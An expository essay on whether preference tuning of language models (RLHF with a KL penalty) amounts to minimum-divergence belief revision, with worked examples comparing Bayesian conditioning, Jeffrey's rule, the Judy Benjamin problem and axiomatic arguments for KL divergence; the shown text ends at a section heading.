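# Is alignment fine-tuning belief revision? Preference tuning as minimum-divergence updating

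## Preference tuning and the rules for changing a probability distribution

Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better and adjust the model to make responses of the preferred kind more likely. They usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting probabilities. This procedure resembles belief revision, which philosophers and statisticians have studied for much longer. In belief revision, a person starts with a probability distribution and should change it only as far as new information requires. Whether the two procedures share more than similar formulas is an open question.

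### Language models as distributions over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of a whole response. If x is the prompt and y is a response made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, then

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1).

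For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and it generates a reply by sampling from that distribution. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call the same object a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Developers first set these probabilities through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, began with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor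 of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training at the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

The standard method for that further training dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 and has three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token training on curated prompts paired with good responses, so that the model learns the question-and-answer format. Around 10,000 examples were enough at the time.

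In the second step people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and judgements comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests:

probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

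Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives it about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The scores also pool the judgements of many labellers, so the reward model estimates an average taste that perhaps no single labeller has.

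The third step is preference tuning itself. The model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The tuning objective

If reward were all that counted, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response scored highest. Developers don't want that, partly because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and hard optimisation against a stand-in tends to find its mistakes. So the objective has a second term. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

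expected reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference, a frozen copy of the model as it stood when this stage began. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)], summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence is the average log ratio between two distributions, with the average taken under the first. When Q is the tuned model and P is the reference, the ratio is a response's density ratio, its probability after tuning divided by its probability before. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. If tuning drives a response's probability from 0.5 to zero, KL(π ‖ π_ref) stays finite because the average under π no longer includes that response, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) becomes infinite.

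The penalty weight β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference. Lambert describes a trade-off between keeping the model near its starting point, which a large β favours, and leaving the optimiser freer to increase reward. The distribution that exactly maximises the objective has a simple closed form, the reference reweighted by an exponential of the reward, and much of the case for reading tuning as belief revision depends on this form.

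RLHF normally treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode, with a single reward for the whole response, so the objective concerns distributions over entire responses, one prompt at a time. The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so if we call it a prior, it is one that developers have already adjusted once.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, raising the density ratio of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. It aims at the same penalised objective, with β times the log density ratio serving as the reward.

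Tuning recipes have grown well beyond three steps. InstructGPT used comparisons on 33,000 prompts and then reinforcement learning on 31,000. Tülu 3 used about a million supervised examples, about a million preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Leading models now go through many rounds of tuning. A single update from one distribution to another is therefore an idealisation of one stage, though that stage is the one people usually have in mind when they compare tuning with belief revision.

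### Changing one's mind as little as possible

Belief revision became its own field in the 1980s, growing out of work on updating databases and philosophical work on rational change of opinion. Its dominant theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the model represents a state of belief as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. To revise by a new sentence p, one first withdraws whatever implies that p is false, and then adds p. The result must contain p and be consistent, unless p itself is contradictory, and one should give up as few beliefs as possible.

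Belief revision can be pictured geometrically, with the possible worlds that fit the old beliefs as a disc and larger spheres around it adding less and less similar worlds. Revising by p means moving to the p-worlds (those where p is true) in the smallest sphere that contains any. If some worlds in the disc already satisfy p, revision keeps those and drops the rest.

Minimum-divergence updating applies the same idea to probability distributions instead of worlds. Among the distributions that satisfy a new constraint, it chooses the one closest to the old distribution, with closeness usually measured by KL divergence instead of spheres. Two older rules for changing probabilities agree with it under suitable conditions.

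The first rule is conditioning, or Bayes's rule for learning an event for certain. Let P be the old distribution and E the event. Conditioning discards every possibility outside E and divides the probability of each one inside E by P(E), so that they sum to 1 again. The ratios between the remaining probabilities don't change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rule gives no answer when P(E) is zero. So someone who has conditioned on E can't later condition on its negation, which now has probability zero. AGM revision, unlike strict conditioning, lets a reasoner take back a full belief.

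Conditioning also needs something to be certain of, and experience often fails to supply it. A glimpse of a coat in bad light may leave a witness 70 per cent confident that it was green, with no statement about the glimpse that she would swear to. Jeffrey's rule, the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers such cases. Divide the possibilities into cells E₁, E₂ and so on that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Experience assigns the cells new probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Each possibility y in a cell Eᵢ then gets

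P′(y) = P(y | Eᵢ) × qᵢ.

The probabilities inside a cell grow or shrink together and remain in proportion. When one cell receives probability 1, the formula reduces to conditioning.

Jeffrey's rule requires rigidity, meaning that the probabilities conditional on each cell do not change: P′(y | Eᵢ) = P(y | Eᵢ). For the witness, this means that the glimpse changed her other opinions only by changing her opinion about the colour. If the glimpse also suggested that the coat was wet, and she had divided the possibilities by colour alone, rigidity would fail and the rule would give the wrong answer.

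Belief revision theorists disagree about whether a reasoner must always accept new information, as AGM requires. Some models let the reasoner reject an implausible input or accept only part of it. The tuning objective is closer to these models than to AGM because it imposes no hard constraint. It trades off reward against divergence from the reference distribution, and β determines how much the input changes the distribution.

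### Four responses to one prompt

Lambert notes that a pretrained model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with more questions of the same kind, as if completing a quiz. To compare the rules, suppose that only four responses to this prompt are possible, with the invented probabilities in the second column. The first two (A1 and A2) are acceptable, and the other two (U1 and U2) are not.

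| Response | Before | Conditioning on "acceptable" | Jeffrey's rule, target 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: "The capital of France is Paris." | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A2: "Paris. It lies on the Seine." | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| U1: "What is the capital of Germany?" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| U2: "Look it up yourself." | 0.30 | 0 | 0.075 |

The acceptable responses start with a total probability of 0.20. Conditioning divides each of their probabilities by 0.20 and sets the others to zero. Jeffrey's rule, with a target of 0.8 for the acceptable cell, multiplies the probabilities of acceptable responses by 4 and those of unacceptable ones by a quarter. Under both rules A1 remains three times as likely as A2, and under Jeffrey's rule U1 and U2 also keep their ratio of five to three. Revising the probabilities of A1, A2, U1 and U2 to 0.40, 0.40, 0.125 and 0.075 also puts 0.8 on the acceptable responses,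 but it breaks rigidity by lowering the probability of A1 given an acceptable response from 0.75 to 0.50. A reward that favoured brevity as well as acceptability could easily cause such a change.

The same example shows the effect of the penalty weight β. Let the reward be 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for an unacceptable one, and let a distribution's score be its expected reward minus β times its divergence from the original. The original distribution has an expected reward of 0.2 and zero divergence. The conditioned distribution has an expected reward of 1 and a divergence of about 1.61 (using natural logarithms), and the Jeffrey distribution has an expected reward of 0.8 and a divergence of about 0.83. At β = 0.1 the conditioned distribution scores best, with 0.84 against 0.72 for the Jeffrey distribution and 0.20 for the original. At β = 0.5 the Jeffrey distribution scores best,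 with 0.38, while the conditioned distribution and the original both score about 0.20. At β = 1 both revised distributions score below zero, so the original scores best.

### Producing a sentence and believing it

Each figure in the table is the probability that a model produces a certain string of words, which is different from a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "credences" for uncertain beliefs, which we hold to various degrees, and "full beliefs" for those we treat as certain. Before tuning, the model in the example names Paris as the capital of France with probability 0.20. That doesn't show that its credence in Paris is 0.20, because the other 0.80 went to another quiz question and a snub, neither of which bears on French geography. Tuning raises the probability to 0.80 without providing any new information about France.

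Credences and output probabilities also follow different rules. Credences attach to propositions, so two wordings of one claim should get the same credence, but A1 and A2 give the same answer and one is three times as likely as the other. A reasoner's credences in a claim and its negation should also add up to 1. The probabilities of producing "Paris is the capital" and "Paris is not the capital" need not, and after most prompts both are close to zero.

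Output probabilities can still be evidence about credences. If a prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, the probability the model gives to "true" is a reasonable first guess at its credence, assuming it has credences. Preference tuning makes this guess less reliable, because raters may prefer confident or agreeable answers, and the tuned probability will reflect those preferences as well as what the model represents as likely.

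The belief-revision reading needs a proposition for the belief to be about, and "Paris is the capital of France" is a poor candidate. "The next response will be acceptable" might serve, and so might "the speaker in this text is a helpful assistant", but these lead to quite different accounts of what tuning does. Or tuning may involve no proposition, and change a policy by a rule that happens to resemble the rule for changing beliefs. The history of the AGM model gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since the model grew partly out of attempts by Alchourrón and Makinson to formalise changes in legal codes, which don't have beliefs. Others have since adapted it to norms and preferences, with substantial modifications. A proof that tuning follows a rule of minimal change would therefore not settle whether tuning changes a belief or something else, such as a policy.

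### Selecting dispositions or installing them

A more practical question behind the choice between these accounts is whether preference tuning selects among dispositions that pretraining left in the model or installs new ones. A disposition here is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a class of prompts.

Lambert has long described post-training, all the training after pretraining, in terms of selection. On this "elicitation" view, it draws out and amplifies valuable behaviour that the pretrained model already had, much as a Formula 1 team spends a season getting more speed from a chassis it can't replace. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its second version changed only the post-training, and its average on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The gain shows how much post-training can add to a fixed starting point, but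 not that the added ability was already there, since we would expect the same jump if post-training had taught the model something.

A comparison of two versions of Tülu 3 70B comes closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. When prompted to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, both gave similar information, but the second version's answer was longer and used numbered lists and bold headings. This looks like selection among styles, although the comparison used only one, easy prompt.

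Lambert doesn't think the elicitation view holds everywhere. He rejects the stronger "superficial alignment" hypothesis that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a pretrained model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, and he finds it hard to call such a change superficial. He now expects the elicitation view to be right only for lighter training recipes, not the compute-intensive ones behind frontier models. But most of his counterexamples come from training on checkable answers, and preference tuning might be a lighter intervention.

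The rules in the table only rescale existing probabilities. Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule cannot raise a response's probability from zero or change which of two responses in the same cell is more probable. Gradient descent on billions of parameters is not guaranteed to respect these limits. It may stop before reaching the distribution that optimizes the objective, and it changes the model's behaviour on prompts that never appeared in tuning, which the objective does not cover.

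## When minimum-divergence updating agrees with Bayes and Jeffrey

In the example of the four answers about Paris, conditioning on acceptability gave a KL divergence of about 1.61, and Jeffrey's rule with a target of 0.8 gave about 0.83. No other distribution satisfies either constraint with a smaller divergence. Peter Williams proved this in general in *Bayesian Conditionalisation and the Principle of Minimum Information* (1980), and Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, credit him with the first derivation of Bayes's rule from a principle of this kind. His results cover three kinds of new information: an event becomes certain, the cells of a partition get new probabilities, or some quantity gets a new expected value. Conditioning already handled the first kind and Jeffrey's rule the second, but the third had no older rule to compare with.

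### Certainty, partitions and expected values

The proofs all use the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. Let P be the old distribution and Q any candidate for the new one.

Suppose first that an event E, with P(E) above zero, becomes certain. Then Q puts all its probability inside E, where P(y) = P(E) × P(y | E). Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

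KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P(· | E)) − log P(E).

The last term is the same for every Q that makes E certain. The first term is zero only when Q equals P(· | E), so conditioning gives the closest distribution to P, with a divergence of −log P(E). That divergence is 1.61 nats when E has prior probability 0.2 and 13.8 nats when E is a one-in-a-million event.

Now suppose that the cells E₁, E₂ and so on of a partition get new probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. The divergence splits into a part between cells and a part within them:

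KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ qᵢ log [qᵢ / P(Eᵢ)] + Σ qᵢ KL(Q(· | Eᵢ) ‖ P(· | Eᵢ)).

The constraint fixes the first sum. The second is zero only if Q keeps P's proportions inside every cell to which Q gives nonzero probability, as Jeffrey's rule requires. In the Paris example, the revision that put 0.40 on each of the two acceptable answers met the same target of 0.8, but its divergence was 0.95 instead of 0.83, entirely because it changed the ratio of A1 to A2.

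Jeffrey treated rigidity as a judgement about the evidence, to be made case by case. Minimising divergence imposes rigidity automatically, even where the evidence doesn't warrant it, as with the witness whose glimpse also suggested a wet coat. For this reason, *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) rejects the idea that Jeffrey's rule is a special case of minimising KL divergence. The derivation gives the same formula but drops the condition for when to use it. The paper also argues that the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule to evidence that supplies only lower bounds on probabilities need not minimise the divergence.

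The third kind of constraint fixes the expected value of some quantity r at a number c. Define the exponential tilt of P by

P_λ(y) = P(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For every Q that satisfies the constraint,

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P_λ) + λc − log Z(λ).

If we choose λ so that r has expected value c under P_λ, then P_λ is one of the candidates, and it is the closest to P because it makes the first term zero. Such a λ exists whenever c lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of r that P allows, because the expected value of r under P_λ rises continuously from the smallest toward the largest as λ increases.

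A fair die has an average score of 3.5. If new information puts the average at 4.5, the closest distribution to the fair one is a tilt that makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower face. The probabilities for one to six become 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, and the divergence from the fair die is about 0.18 nats. As the required average approaches 6, the tilted distribution approaches certainty of a six, which is also the result of conditioning on a six.

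Van Fraassen (1981) points out in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* that a new expected value is the most general of these constraints, since the others can be rewritten as expected values. An event's probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. With that quantity as the reward, the tilt multiplies the odds on the event by exp(λ) and keeps the probability ratios within the event and within its complement the same, so it is Jeffrey's rule on two cells. Raising the probability of an acceptable answer from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so exp(λ) is 16.

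In the tuning objective, λ corresponds to 1/β, so a factor of 16 corresponds to a β of about 0.36. But Williams fixes the expected value and solves for λ, while developers fix β and accept whatever expected reward results.

Graded rewards weaken the connection with Jeffrey. The tilt still preserves the ratio of probabilities between any two responses with equal reward, so it has the form of a Jeffrey update on the partition by reward level. But Jeffrey took the new cell probabilities from experience, whereas here they come from minimising KL divergence. For the die, every face is its own cell, so Jeffrey's rule allows any six probabilities that give an average roll of 4.5, and only the KL minimisation selects among them.

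### Other measures of distance

KL divergence belongs to a large family, the f-divergences, which take the form

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ P(y) f(Q(y)/P(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives KL(Q ‖ P), f(t) = −log t gives the reversed divergence KL(P ‖ Q), and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence used in statistical tests.

For partition constraints, the choice within this family hardly matters. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in Theorems 5.1 and 6.1 of *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982) that Jeffrey's rule minimises these distances too. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Inside a cell Eᵢ, the density ratio Q(y)/P(y) averages qᵢ/P(Eᵢ), however Q spreads its probability there. The cell therefore contributes least when the ratio is constant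 across it, and only then if f is strictly convex. Variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, uses an f that is convex but not strictly convex. In the Paris example, Jeffrey's answer and the revision that broke rigidity both have a variation distance of 0.6.

The agreement with Bayes and Jeffrey is therefore weak evidence for KL divergence in particular, because a reasoner who minimised chi-square divergence would agree with them just as well.

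The divergence measures give different updates when the constraints overlap. Diaconis and Zabell's example is a contingency table, which classifies the possibilities by two features at once. New information fixes the row and column totals but not the individual entries. In an invented case, responses are brief or long and polite or rude, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. The new information then raises the total probabilities of brief responses and of polite responses to 0.7 each.

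| Distance minimised | Brief, polite | Brief, rude | Long, polite | Long, rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q ‖ P) | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Chi-square | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| KL(P ‖ Q) | 0.514 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.114 |

All three rows satisfy both constraints. Brevity and politeness started out independent, and only the first row keeps them independent (0.49 = 0.7 × 0.7). The chi-square answer makes brief responses less often polite than long ones, and the reversed divergence makes them more often polite, though neither constraint links brevity to politeness.

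### When a closest distribution exists

Exactly one permitted distribution is closest to P if the set of permitted distributions is closed (it contains its limits) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), and at least one member has finite divergence from P. This holds for finitely many possibilities, and also for infinitely many if limits are defined using variation distance.

Each condition rules out a particular failure. The constraint "the probability of E is above 0.8" is not closed, so starting from 0.5 there is no closest distribution, because one can always get closer by moving nearer to 0.8. "The coin's probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9" is not convex, and from 0.5 both values are equally close. If P(E) is zero, every distribution that gives E some probability is infinitely far away, so minimum-divergence updating cannot choose among them, just as conditioning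 cannot. Convexity makes the closest distribution unique because KL divergence is strictly convex in Q. If two permitted distributions tied for closest, their equal mixture would also satisfy the constraint and would be closer than either.

Williams also noted that minimum-divergence updating under a convex constraint rules out a possibility only when the constraint requires it, as when the constraint makes something else certain. Suppose P gives y positive probability, and so does some distribution that satisfies the constraint and has finite divergence from P. If the closest distribution Q* gave y zero probability, mixing a tiny amount of the other distribution into Q* would produce one that still satisfies the constraint but is closer to P. The mixture is closer because the slope of t log t goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero from above, so the reduction in divergence from giving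 y some probability outweighs any other change.

Other divergences lack this property. If the total probabilities of brief responses and of polite responses both rise to 0.8, minimizing KL divergence leaves a probability of 0.04 on long, rude responses. Minimizing chi-square divergence gives them zero probability, even though the constraints allow a positive one.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

Van Fraassen had been sympathetic to minimum-divergence updating, partly because it agreed with Bayes and Jeffrey where those rules applied. He then looked for a simple case where neither rule applied. In his story, loosely based on the film *Private Benjamin*, a soldier named Judy is lost during war games. The area has a Blue half, which is friendly, and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four quadrants a probability of 1/4.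 Her base then radios that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in its Headquarters area is 3/4, and the radio goes dead. What probability should she now give to being in Blue territory?

The message fixes a conditional probability and leaves the probability of Red open, so it gives no partition its new probabilities. To find the closest distribution, write b for the new probability of Blue. The split used for Jeffrey's rule gives the total cost of any b:

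b log(2b) + (1 − b) log(2(1 − b)) + (1 − b)K,

where K is the divergence between the new and old distributions within Red:

K = 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.131.

The first two terms are lowest at b = 1/2. The third is K times the probability that stays in Red, so moving some probability to Blue reduces it. The sum is smallest where b/(1 − b) = exp(K), which gives b ≈ 0.533. Judy ends with probabilities of about 0.351 for Red Headquarters, 0.117 for Red Second Company and 0.266 for each Blue quadrant. The divergence is then 0.063, only slightly below the 0.065 that would result from leaving Blue at 1/2.

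The direction of the shift bothered van Fraassen more than its size. K is positive for every message except one that repeats the prior odds, so almost any news about the odds within Red makes Judy more confident that she is in Blue. A report of 7/8 raises her probability of Blue to 0.58, and as the reported figure approaches 1, that probability approaches 2/3. The more likely she is to be at the enemy's headquarters if she is in Red, the surer she becomes that she is among friends, which van Fraassen compared to "wishful thinking". Grove and Halpern (2013) report in *Probability Update* that most people he put the problem to thought the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2. They add the awkward question of whether Judy should raise her probability of Blue before hearing the message, if she knew in advance that one was coming and that it would not repeat the prior odds.

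Williams's reply, which van Fraassen added in a footnote while the paper was in press, concerns the case where the reported figure reaches 1. The message then amounts to "you are not in Red Second Company's area". Conditioning on that removes one of four equal quadrants and leaves Blue with 2/3, which is the limit that the minimum-divergence answers approach. A rule that otherwise held Blue at 1/2 would either contradict conditioning when the figure reaches 1 or have to jump to 2/3 there. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compared this limiting case with the Sleeping Beauty problem, another puzzle about a person judging her own location, in that case in time.

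Grove and Halpern argue that the message at the end point need not mean what Williams took it to mean. They treat the broadcast as a true statement about the base's beliefs and let Judy condition on it in a larger space containing every distribution the base might hold over the quadrants. They assume that Judy starts with a uniform distribution over these possibilities, that the base would always have sent a message of this form, and that she trusts the base enough to adopt the average of its possible beliefs as her own. Under these assumptions, the base's probability for Blue is independent of its probability for Headquarters given Red, so learning the second doesn't change her estimate of the first. Her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 for every reported figure, including 1, which they read as "within a small margin of 1".

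The derivation supports the popular answer, but only by relying on details that the story doesn't supply. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that "uniform" has no unique meaning for a continuous space and that other assumptions could give different answers. If someone at the base had seen through binoculars that the Red Second Company area was empty and reported that, 2/3 would be correct.

Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that no other account of the base could make 0.533 the result of conditioning, strengthening an objection that Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had raised in 1971. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in a different paper titled *Updating Probabilities*, extend the point to simpler cases. They first show that conditioning itself can go wrong when a reasoner ignores how the information reached her. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows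 where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 equal chances. Conditioning on "the host opened door 3" gives door 2 a probability of 2/3, if the host chooses at random when he has a choice. Minimising the divergence subject to zero probability for door 3 wrongly gives equal chances, because it is equivalent to conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3".

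Conditioning on the content of a message alone is safe when every possibility compatible with the message was equally likely to produce it. The longer version of *Updating Probabilities* gives the corresponding condition for Jeffrey's rule, which is that every possibility within a cell must have been equally likely to lead to the observation. Grünwald and Halpern found no comparable condition for minimum-divergence updating in general. Their test case is two overlapping events that are given new probabilities, as in the table of brief and polite responses. With this structure, the method matches conditioning on the full situation only in essentially trivial cases.

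Other replies change the measure or reinterpret the message. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* argues that Jeffrey's rule can handle the case if it is applied to the partition into Red Headquarters, Red Second Company and Blue, with targets of 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. The target for Blue then has to be justified. The philosophers Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn favour minimising the reversed divergence KL(P ‖ Q), which does keep Blue at 1/2. Its penalty for revising the probabilities within Red is weighted by Red's old probability, so moving probability to Blue doesn't reduce it. However, the reversed divergence becomes infinite when the message rules a quadrant out, so minimising it gives no answer in the one case where everyone knows the result of conditioning.

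On the other side, McCutcheon's *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019) discusses Anubav Vasudevan's attempt to make sense of the 0.533 answer. Vasudevan's *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) treats Judy as charitably assuming that her informant's report leaves out nothing relevant. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) contends that the intuitive approach to the case, properly worked out, supports minimum divergence, and that opponents rely on unjustified independence assumptions.

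The problem has no agreed solution. Williams shows that no rule can both keep the probability of Blue at 1/2 throughout and treat a report of certainty as an ordinary event. But Grove and Halpern seem right that the words of the message don't determine which event Judy has learned.

### What a pairwise comparison fixes

Preference data have a similar form to Judy's radio message. A judge who prefers one response to another tells us how the two compare, but not how probable the pair should be among all responses. If we turned this judgement into a constraint on the model's distribution, it would fix conditional odds, as Judy's message does.

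In the Paris example, suppose the update must make A1, "The capital of France is Paris", three times as probable as U1, the question about Germany. A1 and U1 started at 0.15 and 0.50. The closest distribution that meets this requirement gives them 0.378 and 0.126, so their combined probability falls from 0.65 to about 0.50. The probability they lose goes to the two responses that the judge never saw. For example, "Look it up yourself" rises from 0.30 to 0.43.

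The parallel is only formal, and preference tuning doesn't impose this constraint. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three-to-one odds of being preferred imply a reward gap of log 3, and the exact optimum multiplies the old odds between the responses by 3 raised to the power 1/β. Old odds of 0.3 to 1 become 0.9 to 1 when β is 1, and 2.7 to 1 when β is 0.5. The reward model also scores the unseen responses, and those scores help determine their new probabilities. Unlike the base's message to Judy, a judge's preference isn't information about where anything is. Judy's problem shows the risk of treating conditional odds as a complete instruction for an update.

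### The order of updates

Conditioning on E and then on F gives the same result as conditioning on F and then on E, since both orders leave only the possibilities where E and F are true. With Jeffrey's rule, the order can matter. The simplest case is two updates on the same partition, where the later target replaces the earlier one. If a first glimpse sets the witness's probability of a green coat to 0.7 and a second sets it to 0.4, she ends at 0.4. With the glimpses reversed, she ends at 0.7.

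The interference is less obvious when the updates use different partitions. In the Paris example, we can label A2 and U2 short and A1 and U1 long. One Jeffrey update sets the probability of acceptable answers to 0.8, and the other sets the probability of short answers to 0.5.

| Procedure | A1 | A2 | U1 | U2 | Acceptable | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable first, then short | 0.414 | 0.364 | 0.086 | 0.136 | 0.777 | 0.5 |
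| Short first, then acceptable | 0.494 | 0.306 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.8 | 0.411 |
| Both constraints together | 0.423 | 0.377 | 0.077 | 0.123 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In each of the first two rows, the second update disturbs the target that the first had met. Diaconis and Zabell showed that if every cell of one partition overlaps every cell of the other and all the targets are positive, the order of the updates makes no difference exactly when each update, applied to the original distribution, leaves the probabilities of the other partition's cells unchanged. Two partitions that are independent under P meet this condition for any targets. Acceptability and length are not independent in the example, because short answers had a quarter of the acceptable probability but three eighths of the unacceptable probability.

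The last row satisfies both constraints. One way to get this result is to alternate the two Jeffrey updates until neither changes anything, which statisticians call iterative proportional fitting. The limit is the distribution closest to the original among those that satisfy both constraints, and it is the same whichever update comes first.

More generally, the order of arrival stops mattering if the constraints are affine and each new one adds to the old ones instead of replacing them. An affine constraint is a linear equation in the probabilities, such as a fixed cell probability, a fixed expected value or Judy's conditional odds. If P₁ is the closest distribution to P under such a constraint, the formula for the exponential tilt implies that

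KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P₁) + KL(P₁ ‖ P)

for every other Q that satisfies it. This is the analogue of Pythagoras's theorem. The last term doesn't depend on Q, so once the first constraint is in place, looking for the distribution closest to P₁ under further constraints is the same as looking for the one closest to P. Inequalities can break the result. If the first constraint says "at least 0.5 short answers", the first update moves probability to meet it, and a later constraint might have produced enough short answers without that move.

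Soft evidence multiplies odds by fixed factors rather than setting a target probability, so updates on it always commute. Applying one exponential tilt to the output of another is the same as applying a single tilt with the sum of their exponents. Inputs such as "this glimpse favours green by three to one" can therefore be applied in any order with the same result, but order can matter for inputs that set a target, such as "be 0.7 confident of green".

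### The axiomatic case for KL divergence

Agreement with Bayes and Jeffrey doesn't single out KL divergence, and Judy Benjamin counts against it, at least at first sight. Its defenders usually rely on a different argument. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, asked what any method of updating on expected values should be like, without first asking what "information" or "distance" means. Their principle was that if a problem can be solved in more than one way, the answers should agree. They turned it into four axioms:

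1. The method gives a single answer.
2. The answer doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the possibilities.
3. Separate information about independent systems leads to the same result whether one treats the systems separately or together.
4. Information about a subset of the possibilities leads to the same result whether one works with the conditional distribution on that subset or with the full distribution.

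Shore and Johnson proved that minimising KL(Q ‖ P) satisfies all four axioms, and that minimising any other function either gives the same distributions or violates one of them.

The third axiom rules out two of the three measures, as the table of brief and polite responses shows. If separate updates move brevity to 0.7 and politeness to 0.7, a joint update should give 0.49 to responses that are both, and only KL(Q ‖ P) does so. The fourth axiom allows what happens to Judy, because it governs only her probabilities within Red, which come out at 3/4 and 1/4 either way, and doesn't require Red as a whole to keep its probability.

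Grove and Halpern, following the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink, call axioms of this kind plausible but "certainly not compelling". Uffink and S. N. Karbelkar made a more specific complaint, which Caticha and Giffin describe and try to answer. The complaint depends on whether a reasoner merely has no evidence against the independence of two systems or knows that they are independent. If she knows this, she can impose independence as a further constraint, and then many measures pass the test. In the brevity and politeness example, only one distribution satisfies both totals and independence, so every measure selects it. The measures that pass form a family, indexed by a number η, and update in the same way as the generalised entropies of Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis. KL(Q ‖ P) is the member with η = 0, and the reversed divergence, which leaves Judy's probability at 1/2, is the member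 with η = −1.

Caticha and Giffin accept the weaker axiom and argue that it is enough if the method must be universal. A universal method has to use the same measure for every system and every combination of independent systems, and they conclude that only η = 0 allows this. The argument has force for someone who wants a single method for all problems. Grove and Halpern doubt that a satisfactory one exists, and anyone who shares their doubt can reject the universality requirement.

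In a later review, *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, Caticha (2021) defends the method on practical grounds. He treats KL divergence as a tool designed so that beliefs change only as far as new information requires, and systems believed independent stay so until there is evidence of a connection. He says that nature doesn't impose these criteria and that the method succeeds if it works as designed. He also leaves it to the reasoner to decide beforehand whether to accept a constraint, since a false constraint changes a distribution just as effectively as a true one.

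## The view that tuning conditions the pretrained distribution on reward

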